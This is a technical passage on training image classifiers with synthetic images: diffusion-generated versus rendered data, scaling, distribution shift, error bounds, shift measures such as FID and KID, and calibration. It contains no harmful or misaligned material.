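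| Prompt (accuracy on photographs, %) | Guidance 7.5 | Guidance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 63.5 |
| Class name and broader category | 46.9 | 63.4 |
| Class name and definition | 47.9 | 64.8 |
| Class name, broader category and a place | 51.5 | 63.1 |

The same network trained on the real photographs scored 87.4%. Lowering the guidance raised accuracy by 12 to 20 points, far more than any change to the wording of the prompts. Adding random places to the prompts helped at the default guidance but not at the lower guidance, probably because the backgrounds already varied there.

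Some of the images set in random places did not contain the object. Sariyildiz and colleagues regard such images as useful noise, comparable to strong augmentation. The comparison doesn't test this, since each change affected both variety and label errors.

On the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, training on the best synthetic copy gave 42.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for a published ResNet-50 trained on the photographs. But when the researchers froze each network and trained a new final layer on labelled photographs for ten other tasks, the synthetic-trained network averaged 68.4% and the published one 65.7%. The two networks had different training recipes, so a lead of under three points is weak evidence that generated images are better. The results do suggest that the synthetic-trained network had learned good features but misplaced the boundaries between ImageNet's classes. Someone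 with a few labelled photographs could correct those boundaries by retraining only the final layer.

### How accuracy grows with the number of images

A generator can produce unlimited training images, but adding more brings diminishing gains in accuracy. When Sariyildiz and colleagues generated ten times as many images for ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 72.4%. Generating 50 times as many raised it only to 73.3%.

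In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on synthetic images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, generated by Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Muse. They first made 54 synthetic versions of ImageNet with 1.3 million images each, varying the generator, prompt and guidance, and trained a vision transformer on each from random weights. They also measured the images' recognisability, which is how well an existing ImageNet classifier identifies the intended class, and their diversity, which is how widely the features vary within a class.

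Recognisability and diversity trade off against each other. With class names as prompts, raising Stable Diffusion's guidance from 1.5 to 10 increased recognisability from 0.50 to 0.79 and reduced diversity from 0.78 to 0.52. The trained classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 48.1% to 26.1%. Very low guidance also lowered accuracy with some prompts, because too few images showed the right object. The best setting for Stable Diffusion was usually between 1.5 and 2.

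The most effective prompts combined the class name with a caption of a real ImageNet training photograph, such as "Tench, a man holding a fish". They gave scores of 55.0% with Stable Diffusion and 61.5% with Imagen. These captions require real photographs, however, and without them Stable Diffusion's best score was 50.2%, from a set of seven general-purpose sentence templates.

Up to about four million images, the loss on photographs followed a power law,

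*L* ∝ *D*^(−*k*),

where *D* is the number of training images and *k* measures how much each doubling helps. With *k* = 0.3, for example, doubling the images cuts the loss by 19%, and with *k* = 0.1 by only 7%. Generated images had a smaller *k* than real ones in every version. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a later set of test photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's. All the generated images in it come from Stable Diffusion.

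| Training images (accuracy, %) | Real photographs | Prompts with real captions, guidance 2 | Class names, guidance 2 | Class names, guidance 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 36.3 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| 500,000 | 55.7 | 36.7 | 33.8 | 23.4 |
| 1 million | 66.7 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.2 |
| 4 million | – | 52.7 | 44.3 | 25.8 |
| 16 million | – | 54.8 | 45.6 | 27.2 |
| 64 million | – | 55.0 | 46.0 | 26.9 |

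Training on half a million photographs worked slightly better than training on 64 million generated images. Fan and colleagues suspect that the curve flattened after four million images because the network was too small, and a larger network did keep improving up to eight million. Network size cannot explain the last column, which was almost flat from the start even though the same network learned much more from the other images. The limit in that case must have been the images' lack of variety.

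The problem was also concentrated in certain classes. Classes that Stable Diffusion generated recognisably benefited most from extra images, and a few of them improved faster than they did with real photographs. Accuracy on others stayed poor at every training-set size because the generator could not produce correct images of them. A developer can often identify such classes by checking a few dozen images of each before generating millions.

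Training on generated images gave better results than training on photographs on one kind of test. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other depictions of ImageNet classes, a network trained on 64 million generated images scored 69.3%, against 42.2% for one trained on ImageNet photographs. However, the prompts for the generated images came from 80 standard templates, some of which describe a sketch, a cartoon or a sculpture, so the network had trained on the kind of image in the test. This result is a good reason to name the expected conditions in the prompt, but weak evidence that generated images make classifiers more robust in general.

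### Generated images against retrieved photographs

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. A developer who wants pictures of an Airbus A320 could generate them with Stable Diffusion or search LAION-2B directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches. They argue that the generator cannot contain more information about the real images than its training data does, so generated images should have to outperform relevant photographs from the same collection.

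They retrieved photographs whose captions contained a class name or whose features resembled it, and removed copies of test images. For the generated set, they used a language model to write captions for each class and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make images from those captions. They kept the 30% of images per class in each set that best matched the label according to CLIP. They then fine-tuned a CLIP network pre-trained on LAION-2B on one set or the other.

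Across five benchmarks, fine-tuning on retrieved photographs always worked as well as fine-tuning on generated images, or better. The largest difference was on a benchmark of aircraft types. With a new final layer trained on the benchmark's own labelled photographs, accuracy was 64.9% for the original CLIP network, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved photographs. Matching the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved photographs took 500,000 generated images. Even then, the network trained on generated images was worse at naming aircraft without the new final layer, at 28.9% compared with 39.5%. The test without the new layer is closer to the situation of a developer who has no labelled photographs.

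The generated aircraft looked convincing but often had the wrong number of engines or the wrong arrangement of wheels. They also had visual flaws typical of the generator, such as blurred edges. To separate the effects of the content errors and the visual flaws, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. This adds the generator's visual flaws but keeps the content, provided the noise is not too strong.

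Altering photographs in this way lowered accuracy on aircraft at any noise strength. But at a strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the engines remained correct, and the altered photographs still did much better than fully generated images. Wrong content was therefore a large part of the problem with generated images. On ImageNet's broader categories, the flaws made little difference at strengths below 0.5, since a cat with slightly smeared fur is still easy to recognise.

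Retrieval found only 139,000 usable aircraft images among two billion, and it is impossible when the generator's training data are private. Geng and colleagues suggest that generated images could still be useful in that case, because they pass on some of what the private images contain. But Sariyildiz and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly, so a hospital should be cautious about relying on generated images to protect privacy.

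### Newer generators

Later models follow prompts better. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) generated 60,000 images with three models released in late 2025: FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. The images cover the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. A program built each prompt by filling six slots at random: the opening phrase, the subtype ("tabby cat"), the action, the scene, the camera view and the lighting. A fifth of the prompts also included a difficulty such as partial occlusion or motion blur. This is close to domain randomisation applied to text prompts, with over 100,000 combinations per class.

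The labels seem mostly right. A network trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs gave the intended label to 96.9% of the generated test images, close to its 98.8% accuracy on photographs. But ambiguous class names caused some errors. HunyuanImage sometimes generated bulls for "bullfrog", as Stable Diffusion had generated butterflies for "papillon", so the researchers had to add scientific names and regenerate those images.

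Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned 17 networks on the generated images. All 17 had already been trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs, so the results don't show how well a classifier can perform when trained only on synthetic images.

| Network (accuracy, %) | Photographs, before | Generated images, after | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.7 | 98.7 | 52.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 82.8 |
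| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 98.3 | 99.8 | 73.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 98.5 | 99.9 | 92.6 |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 98.8 | 99.8 | 94.5 |
| ViT-Base/16 (transformer) | 95.0 | 99.9 | 95.1 |

Fine-tuning on generated images can evidently destroy useful features, as fine-tuning on renderings does. Khan and colleagues credit the transformers' better results to their attention mechanism, but they also trained the transformers at half the learning rate of the convolutional networks. A lower rate had also preserved more of the useful features in the VisDA-17 experiments. Earlier training may have helped too. After fine-tuning, seven convolutional networks that started from pretrained CIFAR-10 weights averaged about 66% on photographs, while eight networks that had first trained on ImageNet averaged about 80%.

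In the third column, the scores on generated images are nearly the same for a network that kept its accuracy on photographs and one that lost almost half of it. Such scores can be more informative. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, found a positive correlation between errors on real images and errors on images from four generators.

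Khan and colleagues shrank every picture in GenSyn10 from 512 to 32 pixels across, at which size an extra engine on an aircraft would be nearly invisible. The dataset therefore cannot show whether the newest generators draw such details correctly, which is the more important question for industrial use.

Another way to improve the images is to give the generator a photograph along with the prompt. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, did this with a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that accepts images as CLIP features. An unaltered photograph keeps the generator to the right object and style, but the results look too much like the original. Chen et al. therefore mixed the features of two photographs of the same class and set each feature value to zero with 40% probability. When no values were set to zero, the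 results stayed close to the photographs, and when all of them were, the errors of text-only prompts returned.

In a test with 90 ImageNet classes, the method raised accuracy by about 4 points compared with training on unaltered photographs, and by about 8 points for classes with 20 or fewer real images. Half of each training batch in the ImageNet experiments consisted of real photographs, so the method supplements a small collection rather than replacing it.

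### What "synthetic-only" means with a generator

Sariyildiz and colleagues trained their classifiers from random weights, the strictest form of synthetic-only training. But Stable Diffusion had learned from over a thousand times as many real images as ImageNet contains, and the classifiers received part of that knowledge through the generated images. The researchers describe the procedure as distillation, which means transferring what one network has learned to another.

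A generated cat gets its shape from photographs of cats, whereas a rendered gear gets its shape from a CAD file, even if its background is a photograph. A classifier trained on generated images is therefore closer to one with pre-trained weights than to one trained from scratch on renderings. Comparing classifiers trained on generated images and on renderings as if neither relied on photographs for the shapes of objects would be misleading.

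The generator may also have learned from the test photographs, since its training images and ImageNet's both came from the web. Geng and colleagues could delete such duplicates from their retrieved set, but it is hard to remove their influence from a generator that has already been trained.

### Common animals and new machine parts

None of these experiments compares generated and rendered images of the same classes, so the choice between the two methods has to depend on what each gets right.

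For a classifier of common animals, generation looks like the better choice. A developer can name any well-known breed in a prompt, so it is easy to provide the variety among animals that mattered most in Valtchev and Wu's experiment. The generator also supplies realistic fur and plausible poses without any modelling. Guidance should be low, and the prompts should mention the places and conditions in which the camera will see the animals. A person can look at a few images to check that each class name produces the right animal, and CLIP can screen the rest. But if CLIP recognises the animals well enough to do this, it may also be able to classify the real photographs without further training, so a developer should try that first.

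For a new machine part such as a gear, rendering is the better choice because a CAD model gives the correct teeth in every image. The generator was not trained on pictures of the part, and the prompt "first gear" could just as easily produce a gear lever. A detailed description would probably produce a realistic-looking gear with the wrong number of teeth, since Stable Diffusion could not reliably put the right number of engines on one of the world's most photographed airliners. If the two gears at the picking station differ mainly in their teeth, many of the images would then match neither label. CLIP could not filter these out because it was not trained on pictures of the parts either, and a web search would find no pictures of them.

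Generated images can still be useful as backgrounds. A text-to-image model could make hundreds of pictures of workbenches and factory shelves to place behind the rendered gear, and mistakes in the scenery would not affect the label. Running the finished rendering through the generator to make it look more like a photograph is riskier. Even weak treatment of this kind lowered accuracy on the aircraft photographs, although renderings have more realism to gain. Comparing the gear's teeth before and after would show whether the generator had altered them.

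## The distribution shift that remains

Any set of synthetic training images differs in some way from photographs, whether a renderer or a generative model made it. *Adversarial Domain Randomization* (2018) describes the hope behind randomisation, which is that with enough variation the network will treat real data as one more variation.

No renderer reproduces the exact pixel values of a photograph, so photographs will always differ from the training images. It is more plausible that these differences will not change the predicted label. Whether this holds depends on what the renderings leave out and on how the network behaves on images unlike its training images.

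### What randomisation can miss

Widening a range helps only with properties the program already has a setting for. When Carlson and colleagues fitted camera effects to real driving images, their setting for Gaussian blur did not converge. They took this as a sign that Gaussian blur, which softens an image equally in all directions, does not match the blur in real images, and suggested modelling motion blur instead. Gaussian blur of any strength would fail to produce the streaks left by a moving hand.

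Other camera effects are easy to leave out. SynthRender, for example, moves its camera but always aims it at a reference point among the parts. Araya-Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that this does not imitate a camera mounted slightly askew.

Tao and Choi point out that CAD models may omit deformation and surface finish, as well as wear and small manufacturing differences. They add that renderers only approximate how real materials reflect and transmit light.

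The table applies these differences to the picking station with the four similar parts.

| What differs | Example | What the program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and optics | Streaks from a moving hand | A model of motion blur |
| Materials | Highlights on freshly polished teeth | Varied roughness and sheen |
| Wear and dirt | A chipped tooth or a film of oil | Damaged 3D models and dirt textures |
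| Context | Gears stacked in a tray | Rules or a physics simulation for placement |
| Class frequencies | Nine first gears for every second gear | Counts from the production line |
| Objects never modelled | A gear introduced last week | A new class and a new 3D model |

Class frequencies differ from the other rows because every individual photograph may look like some rendering, and the shift matters mainly for ambiguous views. By contrast, if a gear is missing from the list of classes, no variation in the other four parts can enable the classifier to give the right answer.

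Some omissions are easy to find by counting objects but would be missed by comparing only lists of categories. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared real and synthetic drone images for five commercial uses, such as water rescue and checks for illegal parking. The list of categories included people and buses, but the synthetic images contained no labelled example of either. They also differed in the number of objects per image and had too few small objects.

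### How small omissions add up

Suppose that six properties of a photograph matter, such as its lighting, surface, background, viewpoint, blur and obstructions. Suppose also that the range for each property covers 90% of photographs, and that the properties vary independently. The share of photographs that all six ranges cover is then

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

Nearly half of the photographs have at least one property outside its range, although each range looks generous on its own. Each range would have to cover about 98.3% of the photographs for 90% to fall within all six.

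The properties of real scenes are rarely independent. A badly lit corner of a factory may also be dirty, so the same photographs may fall outside several randomisation ranges. If 10% of photographs fall outside each of six ranges, joint coverage can be as high as 90%, when the same photographs fall outside all six, or as low as 40%, when no photograph falls outside more than one.

A classifier can still be right about an uncovered photograph. If it were right on 95% of the covered photographs and 60% of the others, its overall accuracy in the independent case would be about 79%. Randomisation can therefore be useful even when coverage is far from complete, but the result depends heavily on the network's accuracy outside the ranges.

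### A bound on the error on photographs

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit on how much worse a classifier can do on the target than on the source. It applies to problems with two classes. For any classifier *h* of the type being trained,

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d* + λ,

apart from a term for sampling error. Here ε_T(*h*) is the error on photographs and ε_S(*h*) the error on synthetic images, which held-out renderings can estimate.

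The divergence *d* measures how differently synthetic images and photographs can affect classifiers of this type. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of synthetic images and some fraction of photographs, and ½*d* is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. If the pair with the largest difference disagrees on 3% of synthetic images and 40% of photographs, ½*d* is 37 percentage points. The definition uses no correct labels, so the photographs used to estimate *d* don't need to be labelled.

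The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no such classifier does well on both kinds of image, and there is little reason to expect one trained only on renderings to succeed on photographs. With a source error of 1%, the divergence above and a λ of 2%, the bound on the target error is 40%.

The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier with the lowest joint error. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on photographs. By the definition of *d*, this rate is at most ½*d* higher than the rate at which they disagree on renderings. Their disagreement rate on renderings is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

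Removing whatever distinguishes renderings from photographs can lower the bound, but it can increase λ. Reducing every image to a silhouette, for example, would remove differences in texture and lighting but would also make washers that differ only in colour impossible to tell apart in either domain. Measuring λ usually requires some labelled photographs, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, so anyone without them has to assume λ is small.

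The bound is more useful for understanding the problem than for predicting an error rate, because the sampling term that the formula above leaves out is large even for very simple classifiers. For a linear classifier on ten features, with 100,000 unlabelled images of each kind and 95% certainty, that term adds about 21 percentage points to the bound. For a deep network, it would usually push the bound far above 100%.

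### Synthetic images that cover the photographs

Odunlami and colleagues ask when error rates on synthetic images are reliable evidence about error rates on real ones. Like Ben-David and colleagues, they consider two classes, but they also assume covariate shift.

In the favourable case, synthetic images cover all real ones and the density ratio *q(x)*/*p(x)* stays below some number *M*, so no image is more than *M* times as likely among photographs as among synthetic images. A mistake that affects 1% of synthetic images can then affect at most *M*% of photographs, and reducing the synthetic error towards zero also reduces the real error towards zero.

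Odunlami and colleagues prove that learning rates carry over in this case. A learning rate is how quickly the error approaches its lowest possible value as the number of training images *n* grows. If the network is flexible enough to represent the correct rule, their bound on the excess error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/4), so it halves when *n* increases sixteenfold. The bound for photographs shrinks at the same rate but is √*M* times as large. If *M* is 100, the bound is ten times as large, and offsetting that would take 10,000 times as many images. This is a worst-case guarantee, so real networks may need far fewer. If the ratio has no upper limit but a suitable average of it is finite, the guarantee still holds, but at a slower rate.

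Odunlami and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with a simple experiment. The real data were points in a ring, and the synthetic data were points spread evenly over a disk that contained the ring. The researchers trained small networks on each kind of data, 100 times for each training-set size, and tested them on points from the ring. Networks trained on the disk improved about as quickly as those trained on the ring, but their results varied much more when training sets were small, because few points from the disk fell in the ring. The researchers conclude that a project should plan for many more synthetic images than it would need real ones.

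The disk illustrates the aim of domain randomisation. Most of its points are unnecessary, like renderings of checkered gears under pale blue light, but the training examples also cover the kinds of images the network will have to classify.

Full coverage is not useful if the density ratio is enormous. For example, adding random noise to every pixel of every rendering would give any possible image a nonzero probability, so the renderings would formally cover all photographs. But the chance of producing anything like a particular photograph would be so small that the guarantee would be meaningless. Odunlami and colleagues also acknowledge that their conditions are almost impossible to verify for realistic images.

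### Synthetic images that leave gaps

If some photographs lie outside the synthetic distribution altogether, no amount of synthetic data determines how the network will classify them. A rule that labels every image correctly inside the region the synthetic data covers, and incorrectly outside it, is exactly as accurate on synthetic images as the correct rule, so no test on synthetic images can distinguish the two, however many images it uses. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a network flexible enough to approximate this rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on synthetic images and, at the same time, to the highest possible error on the uncovered photographs.

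A classifier trained on renderings can fail on photographs even when the two are almost identical. Suppose a renderer produced only even pixel values and a camera only odd ones. The images would look the same to a person, and the distance between the distributions would be tiny by most measures, but no photograph could occur as a rendering. A network could in principle classify the renderings correctly and reverse its answer whenever the pixel values were odd. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer without some limit on the kind of network.

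The theorem shows only that such networks exist. To find out what ordinary training produces, Odunlami and colleagues started with real and synthetic data on the same disk, divided into two classes by a horizontal line, then gradually moved the synthetic disk away from the real one.

When the researchers moved the training disk upwards, across the line, one class disappeared from the training data and the error on real points rose steeply to chance level. At a shift of about 0.225, the best networks still had the lowest possible error, while the worst already did no better than chance. When the researchers moved the disk sideways, along the line, both classes stayed equally common. The median error stayed well below chance level even after the disks stopped overlapping, although results varied greatly between runs.

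The direction of a shift can therefore matter more than its size. A slight haze over every factory photograph resembles the sideways movement because it affects all four parts equally. If wear makes the first gear look like the second, the shift resembles the upward movement. However, a developer can't tell the direction of the shift from held-out renderings.

### A guarantee for smooth networks

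A network can reverse its answer between odd and even pixel values only if its output changes very abruptly. Odunlami and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the network's score can change per unit of distance between images. The score is the logarithm of the odds, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. They apply a similar limit to the true score, calculated from the correct label probabilities.

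Suppose the network gives a rendering a score of 3, or about 95% confidence, and the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. The predicted label then cannot change within 6 units of the rendering. If the true score is 4 and can change by at most 1 per unit, the correct label cannot change within 4 units. So if the network classifies the rendering correctly, it also correctly classifies every photograph less than 4 units away.

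Every correctly classified rendering has a safe region like this. The excess error on photographs is at most the share of photographs outside all of these regions, even if no photograph exactly matches a rendering.

To test this result, the researchers used a disk of radius 1 for the synthetic data and a thin ring just outside it, with radii from 1 to 1.1, for the real data. A horizontal line again separated the two classes. Every point in the ring is within 0.1 of the disk, so the safe regions can extend into the ring, except near the dividing line, where the true score is close to zero and the regions shrink to almost nothing.

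The guarantee is hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows how quickly the true score changes, and the limit for a deep network can be so large that the safe regions are tiny. A stricter limit makes the regions larger but can leave the network unable to fit the training images. Similar classes leave even less room for safe regions. If the first and second gears differ only in a few teeth, the correct label has to change over a short distance.

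### Big cats and bears

Odunlami and colleagues then tested whether generated images cover real ones. They took eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs each. A vision-language model captioned every photograph, and FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each generated images from all 10,400 captions. HunyuanImage 3.0 was expensive to run, so they used it for only 1,000, which brought the total to 32,200 generated images.

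A classifier built on V-JEPA and trained to tell the generated images from the photographs separated them almost perfectly for all four generators, although many of the generated images look photorealistic to people. V-JEPA is a large vision model, chosen because its training data did not include ImageNet.

They then deliberately built a bad classifier by training a network on correctly labelled generated images and on photographs with reversed labels. Reversing labels requires two classes, so the task was presumably to tell cats from bears. The network misclassified up to 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of photographs, so a developer who tested it only on generated images would have thought it excellent.

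The error on photographs can be at most *M* times the error on generated images, so with these two error rates the density ratio *M* would have to be about 200 or more. The experiment cannot show whether the generators miss some kinds of photograph entirely or produce them extremely rarely, but either would make the theoretical guarantee nearly useless.

The bad classifier also shows why the Ben-David bound is so uninformative about deep networks. If another network of the same type classifies nearly all the generated images and photographs correctly, the two will agree on almost every generated image and disagree on almost every photograph. Half the divergence is then close to 100 percentage points, so the bound allows any error rate on the photographs.

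In the last experiment, the researchers trained 90 networks normally, using only generated images. The networks came from 14 families, including convolutional networks, transformers and simple fully connected ones, and varied in depth, width and other settings. Networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, with an *r*² of 0.92, so a straight line fitted to the 90 pairs of errors accounted for 92% of the variation in error on photographs.

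### Why these results are compatible

The three experiments use different networks, trained in different ways. The V-JEPA classifier learned to find anything that distinguishes a generated image from a photograph, such as a faint regularity in the texture of fur. That regularity does not help a network learn to tell cats from bears if it appears equally in both classes.

The bad classifier had to use such differences to fit its reversed labels. Odunlami and colleagues write that a network like this would almost certainly never arise in normal training. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every flexible network, while the correlation was observed in 90 ordinary ones. The researchers attribute the better outcome to neural networks' inductive biases, their tendency to learn some rules rather than others when both fit the data, but do not explain why these biases work so well here.

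The correlation matches earlier work. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar distributions for many kinds of network, in tasks that included satellite images and wildlife photographs. But the correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for classifying tissue samples. A developer with a new type of image cannot know in advance how strong the correlation will be.

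The synthetic images also came from generative models rather than a renderer. These models had learned from photographs, and each prompt described a particular real image, so the content of the synthetic and real sets was closely matched. Renderings of gears may differ from photographs in materials, clutter and wear as well as in fine texture, which could weaken the correlation. However, the experiment did not randomise the images widely, so it does not test whether deliberate variation improves coverage. The figure of 0.92 may not apply to renderings, although the theorems do, because they do not depend on how the synthetic images were made.

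### Choosing between networks on synthetic images

Error rates on generated images and photographs can be highly correlated without being similar. If every network's error were 20 percentage points higher on photographs than on generated images, *r*² would be 1. The correlation can help to choose a network, but not to judge whether the chosen one is good enough to use.

Scores on synthetic images may not even identify the best network when the candidates are all fairly good. The 90 networks included very different designs, and it is easier to predict that a good design will beat a poor one than to rank two good ones. In the experiments with industrial parts and with GenSyn10, scores on synthetic images were all close to 100%, while scores on photographs differed by between a few points and more than 40. Synthetic scores that close together give almost no basis for predicting which network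 will do best on photographs.

Zhi and colleagues tested whether synthetic images lead to the same choice as real ones. They used existing object detectors without further training, so only the test images changed.

The first test was to find debris on roads. An image generator added debris to real drone pictures, and people checked and labelled the results. All four systems scored lower on the 200 synthetic images than on 76 real ones, but they ranked in the same order. To check whether the matching order could be due to chance, the researchers resampled the images in each set 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the scores each time. No pair of systems clearly switched order.

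The second test used four vehicle and pedestrian detectors, 446 synthetic images from the five commercial uses, and 1,610 real images from the public VisDrone dataset. This time every detector scored higher on the synthetic images. The best detector on the synthetic images was not the best on the real ones, and three of the six pairs of detectors ranked in the opposite order. Zhi and colleagues did not calculate error margins for this test, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

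The two tests differed in their tasks, generators and detectors, so the comparison does not show why only one worked. The first set of synthetic images started from pictures like those in the real test and had almost the same number of objects per image, which may have helped. Synthetic scores were too low in one test and too high in the other, so a developer could not apply a fixed correction to them.

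### Telling real and synthetic images apart

With unlabelled photographs, the simplest way to measure the shift is to train a classifier to separate them from the synthetic images. Ben-David and colleagues describe the procedure. Label every synthetic image 0 and every photograph 1, train on part of the data, and measure the error on the rest. If *e* is the average of the error rates on the two kinds of image, an estimate of the divergence is

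2(1 − 2*e*).

This is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. An error of 5% gives 1.8. The estimate cannot simply replace *d* in the formula, because it uses individual classifiers, whereas the *d* in the bound uses pairs of them.

The result is often a poor indicator of accuracy. The classifier might separate the two sets only because all the photographs are JPEG files and the renderings are not. Converting both sets to the same format and resolution removes the most trivial differences, but a strong network will probably still tell them apart. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) tested two measures of this kind as predictors of accuracy for 12 network designs under six natural shifts. After calibration on artificial shifts, neither was significantly better than a naive baseline.

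Near-perfect separation also does not prove that randomisation has failed. Suppose the renderings evenly cover a space of possible images, and photographs occupy 1% of it. A classifier that labels everything in that 1% a photograph will be right about all the photographs and 99% of the renderings, even though the renderings cover every photograph. Very wide randomisation therefore makes the two sets easier to separate. The classifier is more useful for finding specific problems. If it relies on the edges of the gears, for example, the renderings may need more realistic blur.

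### Distances between features

A second approach passes both sets of images through a pre-trained network and compares the features. *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) describes the two most common measures, both of which usually take their features from an Inception network. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its features and calculates the distance between the summaries. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the features without assuming they follow a bell-shaped distribution. KID is generally more reliable with few images, so it suits a factory with a hundred or so photographs.

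Both measures penalise variety that the photographs lack, which makes them a poor guide to domain randomisation. With a single feature, the squared Fréchet distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Let the photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Widely randomised renderings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 are at a distance of 4. Narrower renderings with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 are at a distance of only 1, so they look better. If both distributions are bell-shaped, however, the density ratio never exceeds 3 for the wide renderings, whereas it has no upper limit for the narrow ones. The set with the worse score covers the photographs much better.

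The measured distance also depends on which network supplies the features. *SDQM* (2025) found that distances for matching pairs of real and synthetic images differed considerably across several networks. A feature distance can also mix up what an image shows with how it looks. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) gives the example of Virtual KITTI and KITTI, whose content matches so closely that a feature distance may understate the difference in style.

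Researchers often use t-SNE to plot image features in two dimensions. *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) includes a plot in which real and synthetic images only partly overlap, for a task where training on synthetic images alone had worked badly. The plot's shape depends on the settings and the features, so the paper treats it only as a qualitative check.

None of these measures uses labels. If someone swapped the names of the two gears in the renderings, every distance would stay the same, but the classifier would mislabel both.

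An easy test that does use labels is to run a network trained on photographs on the synthetic images. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) tested two ImageNet networks on synthetic images of cats and dogs. In one result, the correct class was among the network's top three answers for only 14.3% of the synthetic images. That is a clear warning, but the cause could be badly made images or a difference in style. The test is impossible for the gears because no existing network has learned to recognise them.

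### A small set of labelled photographs

Labelled photographs measure the quantity that matters, which is accuracy on the target.

If a classifier is right on a share *a* of *n* photographs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 √( *a*(1 − *a*) / *n* ).

| Measured accuracy | Margin with 100 photographs (points) | Margin with 500 photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±4.4 |
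| 80% | ±7.8 | ±3.5 |
| 90% | ±5.9 | ±2.6 |

A hundred photographs are enough to show that a classifier with 99% accuracy on renderings has only about 80% on photographs, but too few to choose between two classifiers that differ by a few points. Suppose one classifier is right on 84 of the photographs and the other on 80. On ten photographs, only one of the two is right: the first on seven and the second on three. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven among ten photographs would occur about a third of the time.

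The margin-of-error formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 100 photographs could have a true error rate as high as about 3%, and with 500 photographs the limit is about 0.6%. Margins for individual classes are much wider. If the 100 photographs are split equally among four parts, each part has only 25, and a measured accuracy of 80% on one part has a margin of about plus or minus 16 percentage points.

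These margins are valid only if the photographs are independent samples of the images the classifier will label. Twenty photographs of the same gear, taken within a minute under the same lamp, provide far less information than photographs of twenty gears taken on different days. A developer with time to label only 100 photographs should therefore spread them over several shifts, workers and batches of parts. Even then, the test will probably miss a kind of dirt that appears on one gear in a thousand, and it can't measure the effect of a lamp that the factory hasn't installed yet.

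## Why confidence scores mislead on real photographs

Testing a classifier on a few hundred labelled photographs can show that it is right about 80% of the time, but not which new predictions will be wrong. The confidence score that comes with each prediction can be a poor guide, because a classifier trained on synthetic images can be far too confident about photographs. Ordinary neural network training causes some of this overconfidence, and the shift from synthetic to real images makes it worse.

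### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1, the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are right with probability *p*. No finite test set can check every value, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

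ECE = Σ (*n*m / *n*) × | acc(*m*) − conf(*m*) |.

Here *n* is the number of images, *n*m the number in bin *m*, acc(*m*) the share of that bin the classifier labels correctly, and conf(*m*) its average confidence there. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs at 95% confidence and gets 70 right. They all fall into one bin, so the ECE is 25 percentage points. If it labels another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the second bin has a gap of 5 points, and the ECE for all 200 is ½ × 25 + ½ × 5 = 15 points.

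A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it returns the overall class frequencies for every image. With four equally common parts, such a classifier would always report 25% confidence and be right 25% of the time.

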